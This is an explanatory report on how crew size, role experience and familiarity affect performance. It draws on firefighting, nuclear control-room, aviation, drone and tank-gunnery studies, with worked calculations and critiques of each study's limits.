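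Authority includes the right to settle disputes. Charlie's team was lucky that somebody stepped in and the others agreed. A written role can specify who settles it when two operators claim the same task, and what others may do without asking. It should also specify who may object to an order or stop the work. *A Bottom Up Perspective to Understanding the Dynamics of Team Roles* (Burke, Georganta and Marlow, 2019) reviews research that found people of low status defer more readily to those of high status under stress, when an objection may matter most.

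Crew members also do useful work that no document assigns to them. Burke and colleagues searched memoirs, biographies and first-hand accounts of spaceflight for the roles that crew members took on. They found people who coordinated the work, passed on information, questioned ideas, calmed disputes or kept others entertained. Memoirs probably overrepresent memorable incidents, so they are a poor guide to how often each role occurred. Still, if a crew relies on one person to coordinate the work or question plans, it makes sense to write that duty down before the person leaves.

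The rule for taking over needs a trigger, a named successor and a way to hand the work back. For the crew in the throughput illustration, the searcher's role might read as follows:

> The searcher identifies every new contact and marks it on the shared map. The searcher may redirect any search vehicle but may not send a response vehicle. If three contacts are waiting for identification, the first responder identifies the newest one, tells the searcher, and keeps helping until only one is waiting. If the searcher doesn't answer two calls, the first responder takes over the searcher's whole role and the second responder handles all responses.

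This covers both a temporary overload and the loss of the searcher. But it works only if the first responder has the search display, has permission to direct the search vehicles and has practised using both.

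## What happens when a crew is made smaller

A rule for taking over helps a crew through a temporary gap, but organisations also make crews permanently smaller, to save money or because they can't find enough qualified people. Output rarely falls in proportion to the number of people lost. When a crew goes from four people to three, some jobs take as long as before, some take much longer and some are no longer done.

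The effect of cutting a crew depends largely on which tasks need two people at once. If a ladder takes two people to raise, a crew with one free person can't raise any, and a crew with three can raise only one at a time. Other tasks can be done in parallel, such as searching the bedrooms while someone connects a hose to the hydrant. A smaller crew has to do some of these one after another, and the harm depends on what else was waiting for those tasks to be finished. A busy crew probably drops checks first, because skipping one doesn't delay anyone.

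### Timed house fires

The best measurements come from *Report on Residential Fireground Field Experiments* (Averill, Moore-Merrell and colleagues, 2010), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The researchers timed firefighters at a two-storey house built for the purpose in Maryland. Three engines and a ladder truck went to every fire, with two, three, four or five people on each vehicle, for a total of 8 to 20 firefighters plus a chief and an aide. The vehicles arrived at shorter or longer intervals, and the researchers ran each combination of crew size and interval three times, making 24 tests. Every test included the same 22 tasks, which were assigned to individual firefighters on cue cards.

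Crews of four firefighters finished all the tasks an average of seven minutes sooner than crews of two, a saving of nearly 30%, and 5.1 minutes sooner than crews of three. A fifth person per vehicle saved no more time overall. Halving the crews from four to two made the job take about 40% longer. It would have taken twice as long if the firefighters could have shared all the work evenly.

A simple formula, which is not from the NIST study, gives something to compare these results with:

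total time = S + P / n

Here S is the time taken by steps that must be done in sequence, P is the work that people can share, in person-minutes, and n is the number of firefighters. If going from 8 to 16 firefighters saves seven minutes, then P/8 − P/16 = 7, so P is 112. The formula then gives the expected time saved by each extra person per vehicle.

| People per vehicle | Firefighters | Saving by the formula (minutes) | Measured saving (minutes) |
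|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 8 to 12 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 3 to 4 | 12 to 16 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| 4 to 5 | 16 to 20 | 1.4 | None |

In the tests, adding the fourth person saved the most time. If the work could be divided evenly, the third person would have saved the most and each later one less. One likely reason for the difference is that firefighters often work in pairs. A truck crew of four can put two people on ladders while two search the house, but a crew of three has one pair and one person left over. The same pattern appeared in placing ladders and opening windows, where crews of four were 30% faster than crews of two and 25% faster than crews of three. Because each crew size was tested only six times, the time saved by each added person is less certain than the overall gap between crews of two and four.

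The most useful extra person also depends on the task. Averill and colleagues estimated when each crew would rescue someone from an upstairs bedroom, by adding a minute to the time at which the search began. These are the times from the start of the fire when the first engine arrived early and the others followed closely:

| People per vehicle | Rescue (min:sec) | Water on the fire (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|
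| 2 | 12:47 | 12:26 |
| 3 | 9:03 | 11:24 |
| 4 | 9:10 | 11:11 |
| 5 | 8:57 | 10:33 |

For the person upstairs, nearly all of the benefit came from the third firefighter on each vehicle. Getting water on the fire improved more gradually as crews grew, and even the fifth firefighter helped. In tests by the Dallas Fire Department in 1977, which Averill and colleagues review, crews of three, four or five took a hose to the third floor of an old school. Each extra person made a marked difference, and there was no threshold. Hauling a hose is closer to the evenly shared work in the formula.

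The minutes matter because the fire grows while the crew works. Averill and colleagues used a computer model to estimate how much toxic gas the person upstairs would breathe before rescue. With two-person crews in a medium-growth fire, the dose was far above the level at which children and elderly people might be unable to escape. In a fast-growing fire, it was well above the level that would incapacitate half of the general population. A separate analysis of the same tests found that firefighters in small crews, especially crews of two, had higher average heart rates.

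Some safety rules set a minimum number of people, which a smaller crew can't make up for by working harder. US workplace rules require two people to stand by outside before two others enter a burning building. A four-person engine crew has enough people on arrival, but a two-person crew has to wait for the next vehicle. In the tests with short intervals between vehicles, the truck arrived only a minute after the engine, but the wait could be much longer where the next fire station is far away.

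Some firefighters in the smaller crews tried to save time by raising ladders alone, which the experiments' safety rules did not allow. At a real fire, a small crew might do this and finish sooner, at a greater risk of injury. The measured delays therefore apply to small crews that do all of the work properly.

The results have other limits. The firefighters knew the building and where the fire was. They normally worked in crews of three or four, so they had less practice at the smallest and largest sizes. The firefighters' union, which has an interest in larger crews, was a partner in the project. Firefighters also operated the stopwatches, though the researchers had video to check the times. Every test used the same number of vehicles, so a fire department with 12 firefighters can't tell from the results whether to send four vehicles with three people each or three vehicles with four.

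### Average and peak workload

A crew sized by its average workload over a shift can be too small for its busiest minutes. This mistake is easier to make in a control room or a tower, where most hours are routine, than in a fire crew, which is plainly there for emergencies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crew's routine work would keep one person fully busy, but for ten minutes in one hour there is enough work for four. The average over that hour is (50 × 1 + 10 × 4) / 60, or 1.5 people's work, so a crew of two seems to have capacity to spare, even though it has only half the people it needs during those ten minutes.

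During the ten-minute peak, 40 person-minutes of work arrive, but two people can do only 20. If they take tasks in order, the last task waits ten minutes, and they need another 20 minutes to clear the backlog.

| Crew size | Share of the hour spent working | Longest wait | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 3 | 50% | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 5 minutes |
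| 4 | 38% | None | None |

The four-person crew is idle for most of the hour and would probably look overstaffed to anyone who considered only its average workload. Whether the crew of two is adequate depends on how long the work can wait. A ten-minute wait may be fine for a maintenance request but not for an aircraft on final approach. The illustration also understates the small crew's delays, because it assumes that a backlog causes no extra work, when an unattended fault often leads to others.

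A crew's normal size may include a reserve for peak workload that the official minimum does not. *Issue 175* describes a survey of shift staffing at nuclear plants by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The plants often gave staff emergency tasks that the regulations did not require, and every plant surveyed typically had more people on shift than its required minimum. But the plants were also trying to cut costs. A plant that reduced its shifts to the minimum would comply with the rules but might lack people for tasks in its own emergency plans.

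### Smaller crews in a control room

In the NIST tests, crews had to complete every task, so smaller crews took longer. Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau (2000), in *A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors*, let crews decide what to do and found that smaller crews left some work undone.

The study, run by the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, used eight crews from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. Each crew went through five simulated accidents lasting one to two and a half hours. Four crews, staffed with either four people or three, worked in Loviisa's training simulator, a conventional control room. The other four, staffed with either four people or two, worked in a compact, computerised control room at Halden that represented a more advanced plant. The researchers paused the simulation several times to ask the operators about the state of the plant and have them rate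 their workload from 0 to 100.

Workload roughly doubled after the accident began and was still above its original level at the end. Members of the smaller crews reported a higher workload, and most of the extra workload fell on the supervisor. In the two-person crews, the supervisor also had to do an operator's job, and these supervisors reported a higher workload than anyone else. They said afterwards that they were worried about working effectively under that much stress.

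Crews of both sizes did the critical tasks about equally well, but the smaller crews did worse at cooling down and stabilising the plant. Hallbert and colleagues suggest that the smaller crews dropped tasks they didn't see as critical. This is a sensible response to overload if the crew is right about what is critical. The result also supports the idea that crews drop checks early because checks seldom feel urgent, but only indirectly, since the study did not score checking separately.

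The better crew size depended on the control room. In the conventional room, observers rated crews of four higher than crews of three, and the larger crews understood what was happening better. In the advanced room, crews of two were rated slightly higher than crews of four and had a clearly better understanding. Hallbert and colleagues attribute this to the design of the rooms. Operators in the conventional room worked some distance apart, while those in the advanced room sat close together around a shared overview display and had more automation to help them.

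Another possible explanation is that accidents developed more slowly in the plant that the advanced simulator represented. When the steam generators lost their water supply, for instance, they took about twice as long to boil dry. This gave the two-person crews more time, which lowers the peak workload. Two people might not be enough in a faster-reacting plant with the same screens and automation.

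The evidence for the reversal is also weaker than its statistics suggest. Only two of the eight crews worked in each of the four conditions, so one unusually good or bad crew could have produced much of any difference between them. The analysis of the observers' ratings reports a p value below 0.001 for the interaction between crew size and control room, but its degrees of freedom imply that it treated nearly every rating as independent, even when three observers were rating the same crew in the same accident. Hallbert and colleagues also discuss results with p values of up to 0.20, because they thought missing a real effect was as serious as reporting a false one. That is reasonable for a small study whose results others will check, but not for setting a legal minimum crew size.

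According to *Staffing in small modular reactors*, regulators have not yet decided how many people these newer, smaller reactors need, partly because some companies plan to run several of them from one control room.

### From two pilots to one

Airliners once carried a flight crew of five: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Automation and better equipment reduced that to two, and manufacturers and researchers are now considering one. The second pilot's work would go to onboard systems, possibly including AI, to an operator on the ground, or to both.

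Going from two pilots to one differs from the earlier cuts because it leaves nobody else on board to take over or notice a mistake. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of flights with a single pilot throughout and of a limited version, in which one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other rested. The study concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, the limited version could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The risks it identified included a lone pilot falling asleep or becoming ill, and the loss of cross-checking. Flying with a single pilot throughout is even harder to justify, because there would be no resting colleague to wake.

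Some research seems more encouraging at first. In *From Flying to Monitoring in the Future Flight Deck*, Gao, Xian and colleagues (2024) asked 57 Boeing 737 pilots to make three approaches in poor visibility in a full flight simulator. Each pilot first flew with an instructor monitoring, then monitored while the instructor flew, and finally monitored alone while the autopilot flew. The pilots rated their workload from 1 to 5 after each approach.

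| Setting | Overall workload | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| Flying, with an instructor | 3.54 | 4.05 |
| Monitoring, with an instructor | 2.93 | 3.52 |
| Monitoring the autopilot alone | 2.87 | 3.28 |

The pilots found it about as demanding to monitor the autopilot by themselves as to monitor another pilot. But the study compares monitoring with flying more than it compares one pilot with two. In the "single-pilot" approach, the autopilot did most of the flying, nothing went wrong, and the pilot had to take manual control only after touchdown. A lone pilot who had to fly by hand, talk to air traffic control and work through an engine-failure checklist would have a very different workload.

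All the pilots also followed the same order, so they had already practised the approach twice before they did it alone. Technical problems left the researchers with no flight data, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the pilots monitored well.

Pilots reported putting in less effort when they were alone than when they monitored the instructor. The researchers suggest this was because they had no cross-checks, callouts or briefings to do. If so, a low workload rating partly reflects the loss of checks, which are the second pilot's main safety benefit, and designing a crew to keep workload ratings low might remove them.

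An earlier NASA assessment, which Gao and colleagues cite, found single-pilot operation acceptable in normal conditions but not in emergencies, because of the high workload. Most flights are normal, so an average across flights would favour one pilot, even though airlines need the second pilot mainly for the few flights that are not normal.

### Combined positions at Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. One controller in the tower was handling both local control, which covers aircraft landing and taking off, and helicopter control.

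The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in findings adopted in January 2026, treated the combination as contributing to one of several causes. It put first the decisions made long before that evening. The Federal Aviation Administration had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, had not regularly reviewed the route, and had failed to act on evidence of the danger. The air traffic system also relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other, and the helicopter crew did not keep effective visual separation from the jet.

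The NTSB also found that the tower team had lost awareness of the situation and performed less well. It attributed this to the high workload of the combined positions and to the lack of a process for identifying risks as they arose. As a result, the controllers gave inadequate traffic advisories and did not issue safety alerts to the two crews.

A separate helicopter controller might have had time to give a clearer warning, but might not have prevented the collision, because the route would still have brought the aircraft close together. The crew's size mattered more because the other protections were weak. If the routes had kept the aircraft well apart, a controller's overload would have been less likely to determine whether they collided.

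Combining positions when traffic is light is normal and can be sensible on average, but leaving them combined as traffic builds is dangerous. The controller doing both jobs may be too busy to notice the increase, or may hope that the rush will soon pass, so someone else should be responsible for splitting the positions. A rule for when to split them, such as a set number of aircraft, would also help. Splitting them requires another qualified controller to be available, so combining two positions doesn't always free someone to go home.

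### The case for a smaller crew

Smaller crews have advantages, including fewer pairs of people who have to coordinate. In the NIST tests, adding a fifth person to each fire vehicle did not shorten the whole job, and the two-person crews at Halden performed well in a room designed for a small crew. If automation takes over routine work, the remaining tasks may not keep a larger crew occupied, and bored people can miss things too.

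An organisation might want to remove even one role from a crew when flights last longer than a shift. *Towards Sustainable Operations of High Altitude Platforms* (Fettig, Semke and Hagl, 2026) examines the crew of HAP-alpha, an uncrewed, solar-powered aircraft that the German Aerospace Center is developing to fly at about 20 km. Operating it takes four people on the ground. Its missions should last at least 16 hours, and each person may work for no more than ten, so every role needs at least two people per flight, plus someone on standby. Cutting the crew from four to three would therefore save at least two people on each flight.

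Fettig and colleagues used a European framework for training pilots to list the behaviours each role required, and calculated how much the roles overlapped. They then had one crew fly eight simulated missions of 45 to 60 minutes, three in normal conditions and five with problems such as an overheating engine, a lost radio link or rapidly changing wind. After each mission, crew members rated their workload on a ten-point scale, with higher numbers meaning less spare capacity.

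| Role | Main duties | Normal | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot | Flies the aircraft with stick and throttle | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Remote pilot support | Advises on heading and altitude, sets the autopilot | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Flight test engineer | Monitors the aircraft's systems and deals with faults | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Flight director | Leads the crew, runs checklists, talks to air traffic control | 2.7 | 4.8 |

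On the normal flights, everyone except perhaps the pilot seems to have plenty of spare capacity, but they have less on the abnormal flights. The flight director's average of 4.8 includes a 10 for a mission that failed completely, and would be 3.5 without it. That mission should still count, because a decision about crew size should take into account missions that overwhelm the crew.

To reduce the crew to three, Fettig and colleagues would merge the flight test engineer with remote pilot support. Both roles had low workloads, and they shared most of their required behaviours. By the paper's comparison, 85% of the engineer's behaviours were also required in the support role, and 81% of the support role's were also required of the engineer. A crew of two would combine the engineer with the flight director and the remote pilot with the support role.

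Training a flight director to cover the engineer's role may be much easier than the reverse. The director would need only two additional behaviours to cover the engineer's list, both to do with monitoring the aircraft. The engineer would need 12 to cover the director's, including several to do with leadership. If the two roles merge, it makes sense to start with someone who has been a flight director.

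But low workload in two separate roles doesn't guarantee that one person can do both. The ratings can't be added together, and an average for a whole mission doesn't show when each role was busiest. In the simulator, losing the radio link made the engineer's work much harder, while the remote pilot had nothing to control because the aircraft was flying automatic manoeuvres. Strong winds made the pilot's job harder. Two roles should be easier to merge when their difficult moments have different causes than when one failure would overload both.

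The paper also reports how much of each person's workload came from coordinating with the others, but some of the figures can't be right. For the flight director in abnormal conditions, it gives an average of 7.93 and a median of 3.67 on a scale from 0 to 10. Across five missions, the average could be at most about 6.2 with that median. Coordination workload is therefore weak evidence for choosing one merger over another until the researchers correct the figures.

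If merging roles proves unsafe or ineffective, Fettig and colleagues propose removing a role and spreading its tasks among everyone who remains. For example, the support pilot could take over watching the batteries while the flight director restarts failed systems. This makes it less likely that one person will be overloaded, and each task can go to someone who has the skills and time for it. But the support pilot would then have to tell the director about a failing battery, whereas one engineer could previously have noticed the fault and dealt with it. Merging roles avoids this handoff by keeping both tasks with one person, but that person's peak workload is higher.

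The study tested neither arrangement. Every simulated mission had the full crew of four, and none was long enough to show how people would cope with a sudden failure after hours of quiet monitoring. Fettig and colleagues plan to try the merged roles in the simulator next. Those trials should include failures that require work from both halves of a merged role at once, and they would be more informative if another crew of three flew the same missions with the tasks spread out.

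## Choosing the crew: ability, role experience and time together

A shortage limits which people are available for a crew, as well as how many. A tank company that has lost several people could move each survivor up to the next role, swap people between tanks so that everyone keeps a familiar role, or train outsiders to fill the gaps. The best choice depends on how much ability, role experience and crew familiarity matter. Ability is how well a person can do the task now, role experience is how long they have done the duties of a given role, and crew familiarity is how long the same people have worked together. Commanders often have to give up one to get another. For example, the best available gunner may never have worked with the rest of the crew.

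### Breaking up tank crews

US Army tank crews changed members so often in the 1970s that commanders worried about their gunnery. In *The Effects of Tank Crew Turbulence on Tank Gunnery Performance*, Eaton and Neff (1978) measured how these changes affected the gunnery of M60A1 tank crews. An M60A1 has a gunner, a loader, a driver, and a commander, who chooses the targets and gives the fire command. The researchers used results from Table VIII, a live-fire course on which each crew drove from station to station and engaged targets by day and by night.

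An initial survey covered 211 crews from five battalions in Germany. The typical crew had been together for only one or two months, and 44% had trained together for less than a month. Crew members had usually spent longer in their roles: 12 to 42 months for commanders, 5 to 12 for gunners, 5 to 9 for drivers and 2 to 6 for loaders.

Commanders with more experience in the role opened fire sooner, and gunners with more training hit more targets. Crews also opened fire sooner when the commander and gunner had trained together longer. But how long the whole crew had been together made no significant difference, nor did the driver's or loader's experience. On this course, the loader had usually loaded the right ammunition before an engagement began, and the driver had already moved the tank into position.

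These relationships were small, and a survey can't show what caused them. A battalion might, for example, give its best gunners to its best commanders and avoid splitting them up. Eaton and Neff therefore ran an experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, with 44 crews that had just finished their annual gunnery. They randomly assigned 11 crews to each of four groups, changed the makeup of the crews in three groups, and had everyone fire Table VIII again.

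| Group | Who was in the tank | Crews that finished |
|---|---|---|
| Intact crews | The same four people in the same roles | 11 |
| Strangers | People from different crews, each in their usual role | 10 |
| Moved up | People from different crews, with a gunner as commander and a loader as gunner | 9 |
| Outsiders | An experienced commander and driver, with newcomers to tanks as gunner and loader | 10 |

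The outsiders included cooks, military policemen, mechanics and radio operators. They had three days of training, mostly with small-calibre ammunition, and fired ten rounds from the main gun on the last day. The training covered what they needed for the course and left out tactics and routine maintenance. The researchers then moved them to a different commander and driver, so that these crews were also made up of strangers.

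The strangers in their usual roles shot about as well as the intact crews, with no significant difference on any of the 12 measures. The crews with people moved up a role did much worse. They averaged 786 points out of a possible 2,000 and took an average of 13.9 seconds to open fire with the main gun, while the best averages in the other groups were 1,236 points and 9.6 seconds. The difference was clearest at night. The results may understate it, because they leave out one moved-up crew that failed the course for a serious safety violation.

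The outsiders' crews did not differ significantly from either the intact crews or the moved-up crews, although they did better than the moved-up crews on every measure. These results suggest that the outsiders' crews were not dramatically worse than regular crews, but do not establish that they were equally good. They also had an advantage, because their commanders and drivers had spent the three days on the range as instructors, while the other groups had no extra training.

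The moved-up crews most closely match what happens when a tank loses its commander, because the Army usually replaced commanders with gunners, and gunners with loaders or drivers. This battalion had taught its soldiers about each other's roles in the classroom but had no time for hands-on cross-training. Eaton and Neff changed the commander and the gunner together, so their results don't show which change did more harm. The outsiders' results suggest that a new gunner can manage after a few days of focused training if the commander is experienced.

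This is a reason to change as few roles as possible. If the gunner is missing, training the newcomer as the gunner puts only one person in a new role, whereas promoting the loader and giving the newcomer the loader's simpler job puts two people in new roles. If the commander is missing, moving everybody up puts three people in new roles, while borrowing a commander from another tank can leave the rest of the crew in their current roles.

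A borrowed commander wouldn't know that particular tank, but this may not matter much. Some tanks broke down at Fort Carson, so several crews fired from a different tank than planned, which let Eaton and Neff compare familiar tanks with unfamiliar ones. They ran 36 tests and found four significant differences, three of which favoured the unfamiliar tank, so they put little weight on any of them. However, the tanks were all the same model, and moving to different equipment can be dangerous, as it was for sailors on loan to the destroyer USS John S. McCain before its collision in 2017.

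### What the tank studies could have missed

Kress (1981), in *Validation of Tank Gunnery Training Tasks*, also found no benefit from time together. The study followed the 54 crews of one battalion in Germany up to their annual gunnery test, Table VIII. In the nine weeks before the test, half of the 216 crew positions changed hands, and 47 of the 54 crews had at least one change. Loaders changed most often and commanders least. Neither speed nor accuracy was significantly related to how long the crew, or its commander and gunner, had been together. Gunners with more time in the role hit more targets.

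Kress also found no benefit from the commander's experience, whereas Eaton and Neff did find one. This may be because the course demanded little of commanders. Most targets were close enough to hit without measuring the range, and commanders rarely told the gunner how to correct a miss.

Two studies found no effect of crew familiarity, but they are not strong evidence that it has none. In Kress's battalion, half of the crews had been together for 1.2 months or less, while gunners had spent an average of 17.6 months in the role. Kress could therefore compare new gunners with experienced ones, but had few established crews to compare with new ones. Eaton and Neff had the same problem, because even their intact crews had not been together long and they could find hardly any crews that had been together for a year.

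Gunnery scores also varied a lot for reasons that had nothing to do with the crew. In Kress's study, a crew's accuracy on the two practice courses did not predict its accuracy on the test. At Fort Carson, the intact crews fired Table VIII twice, about two weeks apart, and the correlation between their two total scores was only 0.43. An unreliable score like this hides real relationships, by roughly

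observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

if the other variable is measured perfectly. Suppose the true correlation between time together and gunnery is 0.30. With a reliability of 0.43, the observed correlation would be about 0.30 × 0.66 = 0.20. Kress had figures for 51 crews and would have needed a correlation of about 0.28 for it to be significant, so the study would probably have missed this one. The reliability figure is itself uncertain, because it comes from only 11 crews.

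With 11 intact crews and 10 crews of strangers, Eaton and Neff's experiment could reliably detect only large differences. It had an 80% chance of finding a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. In Kress's battalion, the standard deviation for the share of main-gun targets hit was 15 percentage points. If crews at Fort Carson varied as much, the strangers' hit rate would have had to be about 19 percentage points lower for the experiment to detect the difference reliably. A loss that large seems unlikely, since the strangers did slightly better than the intact crews on many measures, but the experiment could easily have missed a smaller one.

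Strangers may also find gunnery unusually easy to do together because the Army has scripted so much of the communication. The gunner says "identified" on seeing the target and "on the way" before firing, and the loader says "up" when the gun is ready. A gunner who has never met the loader still knows what "up" means. Eaton and Neff expected familiarity to matter more in exercises where crews have to decide more for themselves. Their results are good evidence for keeping people in roles they know, but don't show that a crew with two years together is no better than four strangers.

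### Testing people in the role

Role experience is easy to look up in personnel records, but some people learn faster than others, so a commander may do better to test the candidates. Kress had pairs of commanders and gunners fire a small-calibre rifle, mounted on the tank's gun, at targets one-sixtieth of full size. Pairs that opened fire sooner in the test also tended to open fire sooner on Table VIII (r = 0.38) and to hit more of its targets (r = 0.42 in magnitude). The correlation between the two opening times barely changed when Kress controlled for the gunner's time in the role, so the test gave information that the gunner's experience did not.

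Written tests were much less useful. Gunners' knowledge of how to aim and correct their fire did not predict their results, and neither did commanders' knowledge of corrections. Kress thought this was because the course rarely required these skills, but argued that crews would still need them in combat.

The miniature range was far from a perfect guide, since a correlation of 0.42 accounts for about 18% of the variation between crews. The correlation also came from only 36 pairs. Kress calculated more than 100 correlations between the training tests and Table VIII, so about half a dozen would have been significant by chance. About three times that many were, which suggests that some of the relationships are real.

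The commander and gunner took the test as a pair, so it measured their teamwork as well as their individual ability. A commander who needs a gunner could therefore try several candidates on such a range and compare the results. This would take time, but probably less than finding out on a real mission that the most experienced candidate was a poor choice.

### Accidents on the first day together

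Airlines rely on scripted roles even more than tank battalions do, since they routinely pair pilots who have never met. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) raised doubts about how well scripted roles work for such pairs. It examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators had cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. Among accidents with the relevant data, 11 of 15 (73%) happened on the pilots' first day together, and 7 of 16 (44%) happened on their first flight together.

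These shares mean little without the base rate, the share of all flights that pilots make on their first day together. If airlines formed new pairs every morning, every accident would happen on a first day, whether or not unfamiliarity was dangerous. The table shows how much the conclusion depends on the roster. The rosters are invented. In each one, pilots have never met before a trip and make the same number of flights each day.

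| Length of trip | Flights on the first day | Risk per flight on the first day, compared with later days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | Nothing to compare |
| 2 days | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 3 days | 33% | 5.5 times |
| 4 days | 25% | 8.3 times |

If some of the pilots had flown together before, first days would make up a smaller share of flights, and the added risk would be higher.

With only 15 accidents, the 73% is also very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 92%, so chance could explain the result if the trips lasted two days, which would give a base rate of 50%. Chance would be a much less plausible explanation for three-day or four-day trips. The other 22 accidents lack this information, which adds more uncertainty. If none of them happened on a first day, the share would be 30%, and if all of them did, 89%. Investigators may have been more likely to record how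 long the pilots had flown together when it seemed relevant, which would make 73% too high.

The NTSB did have a base rate for another finding. According to its *Safety Recommendation* (1994), the captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, whereas captains fly about half of ordinary flights because they usually take turns with first officers. The board did not draw a conclusion from this difference alone, but it noticed that captains who were flying often failed to act, for example by not abandoning an unstable approach, and that first officers failed to challenge them.

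This suggests one way unfamiliarity could cause accidents. A first officer who doesn't know the captain may find it harder to tell whether the captain has missed something or is about to deal with it, and may wait too long to speak up. But more than half of the first officers were in their first year in the role. New first officers have had less time to meet the airline's captains, so they are probably more likely to be flying with a stranger. Inexperience in the role could therefore explain some of the apparent danger of first days.

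A NASA simulator study, *Crew Factors in Flight Operations III* (1986), gives better evidence that time together helps pilots. Foushee, Lauber and colleagues compared airline crews who had just finished a trip of several days with crews coming back from time off. The crews who had just finished a trip were more tired but performed better. The researchers attributed this to familiarity, because these pilots had just been flying together, while many of the rested pilots had not.

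A crew that is both rested and familiar might do better than a tired, familiar one, so the result doesn't mean airlines should keep tired crews flying. The tired pilots had also flown more recently, which may have helped them regardless of who they flew with. Even so, the result is hard to explain if familiarity makes no difference. It also gives schedulers a reason not to replace one pilot mid-trip just because someone slightly more rested is available.

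### When time together pays

In *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009) studied project teams at an Indian software company, where the same people sometimes worked together on more than one project. They measured a team's familiarity as the average number of times each pair of members had worked together before. Adding one stranger to a small, familiar team greatly lowers this average. For example, if a stranger joins three people who have all worked together four times, three of the team's six pairs score four and three score zero, so the average falls from four to two.

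Teams performed better when their members were more familiar with one another, and also when they had more experience in their roles. Years at the company had no consistent relationship with performance, so an organisation that uses seniority to decide who is qualified may be using the wrong measure. The study was not an experiment, and managers may have kept successful teams together, so familiarity could be partly a result of good performance. But the study covered teams with a much wider range of shared experience than those in the tank battalions.

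Software developers depend on each other in ways that nobody can fully specify in advance, and have to work out who knows what and whose estimates to trust. The tank crews, by contrast, had a standard phrase for nearly everything they needed to tell each other. Familiarity is therefore likely to help most when people depend on each other in ways the procedures don't cover, as when a cockpit crew faces an unusual fault, and least when each person's duties and signals are standard.

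Familiarity can also make a crew less flexible. *Changes in Team Cognition After a Retention Interval* (Gorman and Cooke, 2011) reports an experiment in which three-person teams flew a simulated drone. After a break of several weeks, some people returned to the same teammates, while others kept their roles but joined people from different teams. Mixing had benefits. People who had to adjust to new teammates seemed to develop more flexible ways of coordinating, while intact teams could rely on habits that worked only among themselves.

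This suggests that people could practise with several different partners before a shortage, so that they are used to working with strangers when they have to. Members of the normal crew would then be somewhat less familiar with each other. A submarine crew that will spend months at sea with the same people may have little use for this flexibility, but a tank company that expects casualties could need it badly.

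When a unit commander has to break up crews, it makes sense to keep people in their roles first and then keep together the pairs that depend on each other most. Suppose one tank has lost its loader and another has lost its commander and gunner. If the second tank's loader joins the first tank, its commander and gunner stay together and everyone has a familiar role. Moving the first tank's gunner to command the second would keep more tanks in use, but it would break up an experienced pair and leave both tanks without a gunner. That would make sense only if the unit commander were confident that two improvised crews would be more useful than one good crew.

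### Where to put the experts

Even when everyone has a suitable role, an organisation with few experts has to decide whether to spread them between crews or put them together. The answer depends on how the crew members' work combines. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two experts each do a task correctly 90% of the time and two novices each do it correctly 50% of the time. They will form two pairs, and each person's success is independent of their partner's.

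Consider first a task such as checking for errors, where it is enough for either person to succeed. If the two people have probabilities p and q, the pair catches an error with probability

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

When both people must succeed, as when one has to identify a target and the other has to hit it, the probability that the crew succeeds is p × q.

| Arrangement | Either person can catch the error | Both people must succeed |
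|---|---|---|
| Mixed: an expert and a novice in each pair | 95% in both pairs | 45% in both pairs |
| Sorted: two experts, two novices | 99% and 75%, average 87% | 81% and 25%, average 53% |

Mixed pairs catch more errors because a second expert adds little when the first already catches 90% of them. When both people must succeed, pairing experts with experts and novices with novices is better on average, because a novice's mistake wastes an expert's good work. The gap is eight percentage points in both cases, or half the square of the difference in ability: (0.9 − 0.5)² / 2 = 0.08. If the novices improved from 50% to 70%, the gap would shrink to two points, and the choice would hardly matter.

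The right measure depends on what the organisation needs, and it isn't always the average. If both pairs must succeed at a joint task, sorting and mixing each give a 20% chance, because all four people have to succeed either way. If only one pair needs to succeed, sorting gives an 86% chance, compared with 70% for mixing. But if each pair has its own ship to keep safe, sorting may be unacceptable however good the average, because the novices have only a 25% chance of success.

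Real partners also affect each other. If the novice deferred to the expert and caught nothing, mixed pairs would still catch 90% of errors, more than the sorted average. It would be worse if the expert relied on the novice and checked less carefully. If the expert's own rate fell from 90% to 74%, mixed pairs would catch no more errors than sorted ones.

A person is also an expert only in particular roles. An excellent gunner might succeed 90% of the time at the gunsight but much less often in the commander's seat, so each role needs its own estimate. Which roles matter most depends on the task. On Table VIII, results were related to the experience of the commander and gunner but not to that of the driver and loader, so a battalion preparing for that course should put its best people in those first two roles. The driver might matter more in a night march over rough ground.

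These calculations also leave out what the novices learn. A novice who works beside an expert can watch the expert work and have mistakes corrected, while two novices may teach each other bad habits. An organisation that keeps its experts together may perform better at first but remain short of experts for longer.

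## Watches, rotation and borrowed personnel

However well a commander chooses a crew, its members have to sleep, so other people have to take over their posts. Crews use the word "rotation" for this and for two other arrangements:

- People go on and off duty, as when a new watch (the group on duty for a set period) relieves the old one on a ship's bridge.
- People change posts during a shift, as when a lookout and a helmsman swap places every hour.
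- Whole crews change ships, so that a ship can stay overseas after its crew has gone home.

Going off duty lets people rest, changing posts keeps them alert, and changing crews gets more use out of a ship. All three arrangements require people to hand over their work and are harder to run when few people are qualified.

### How many people one post takes

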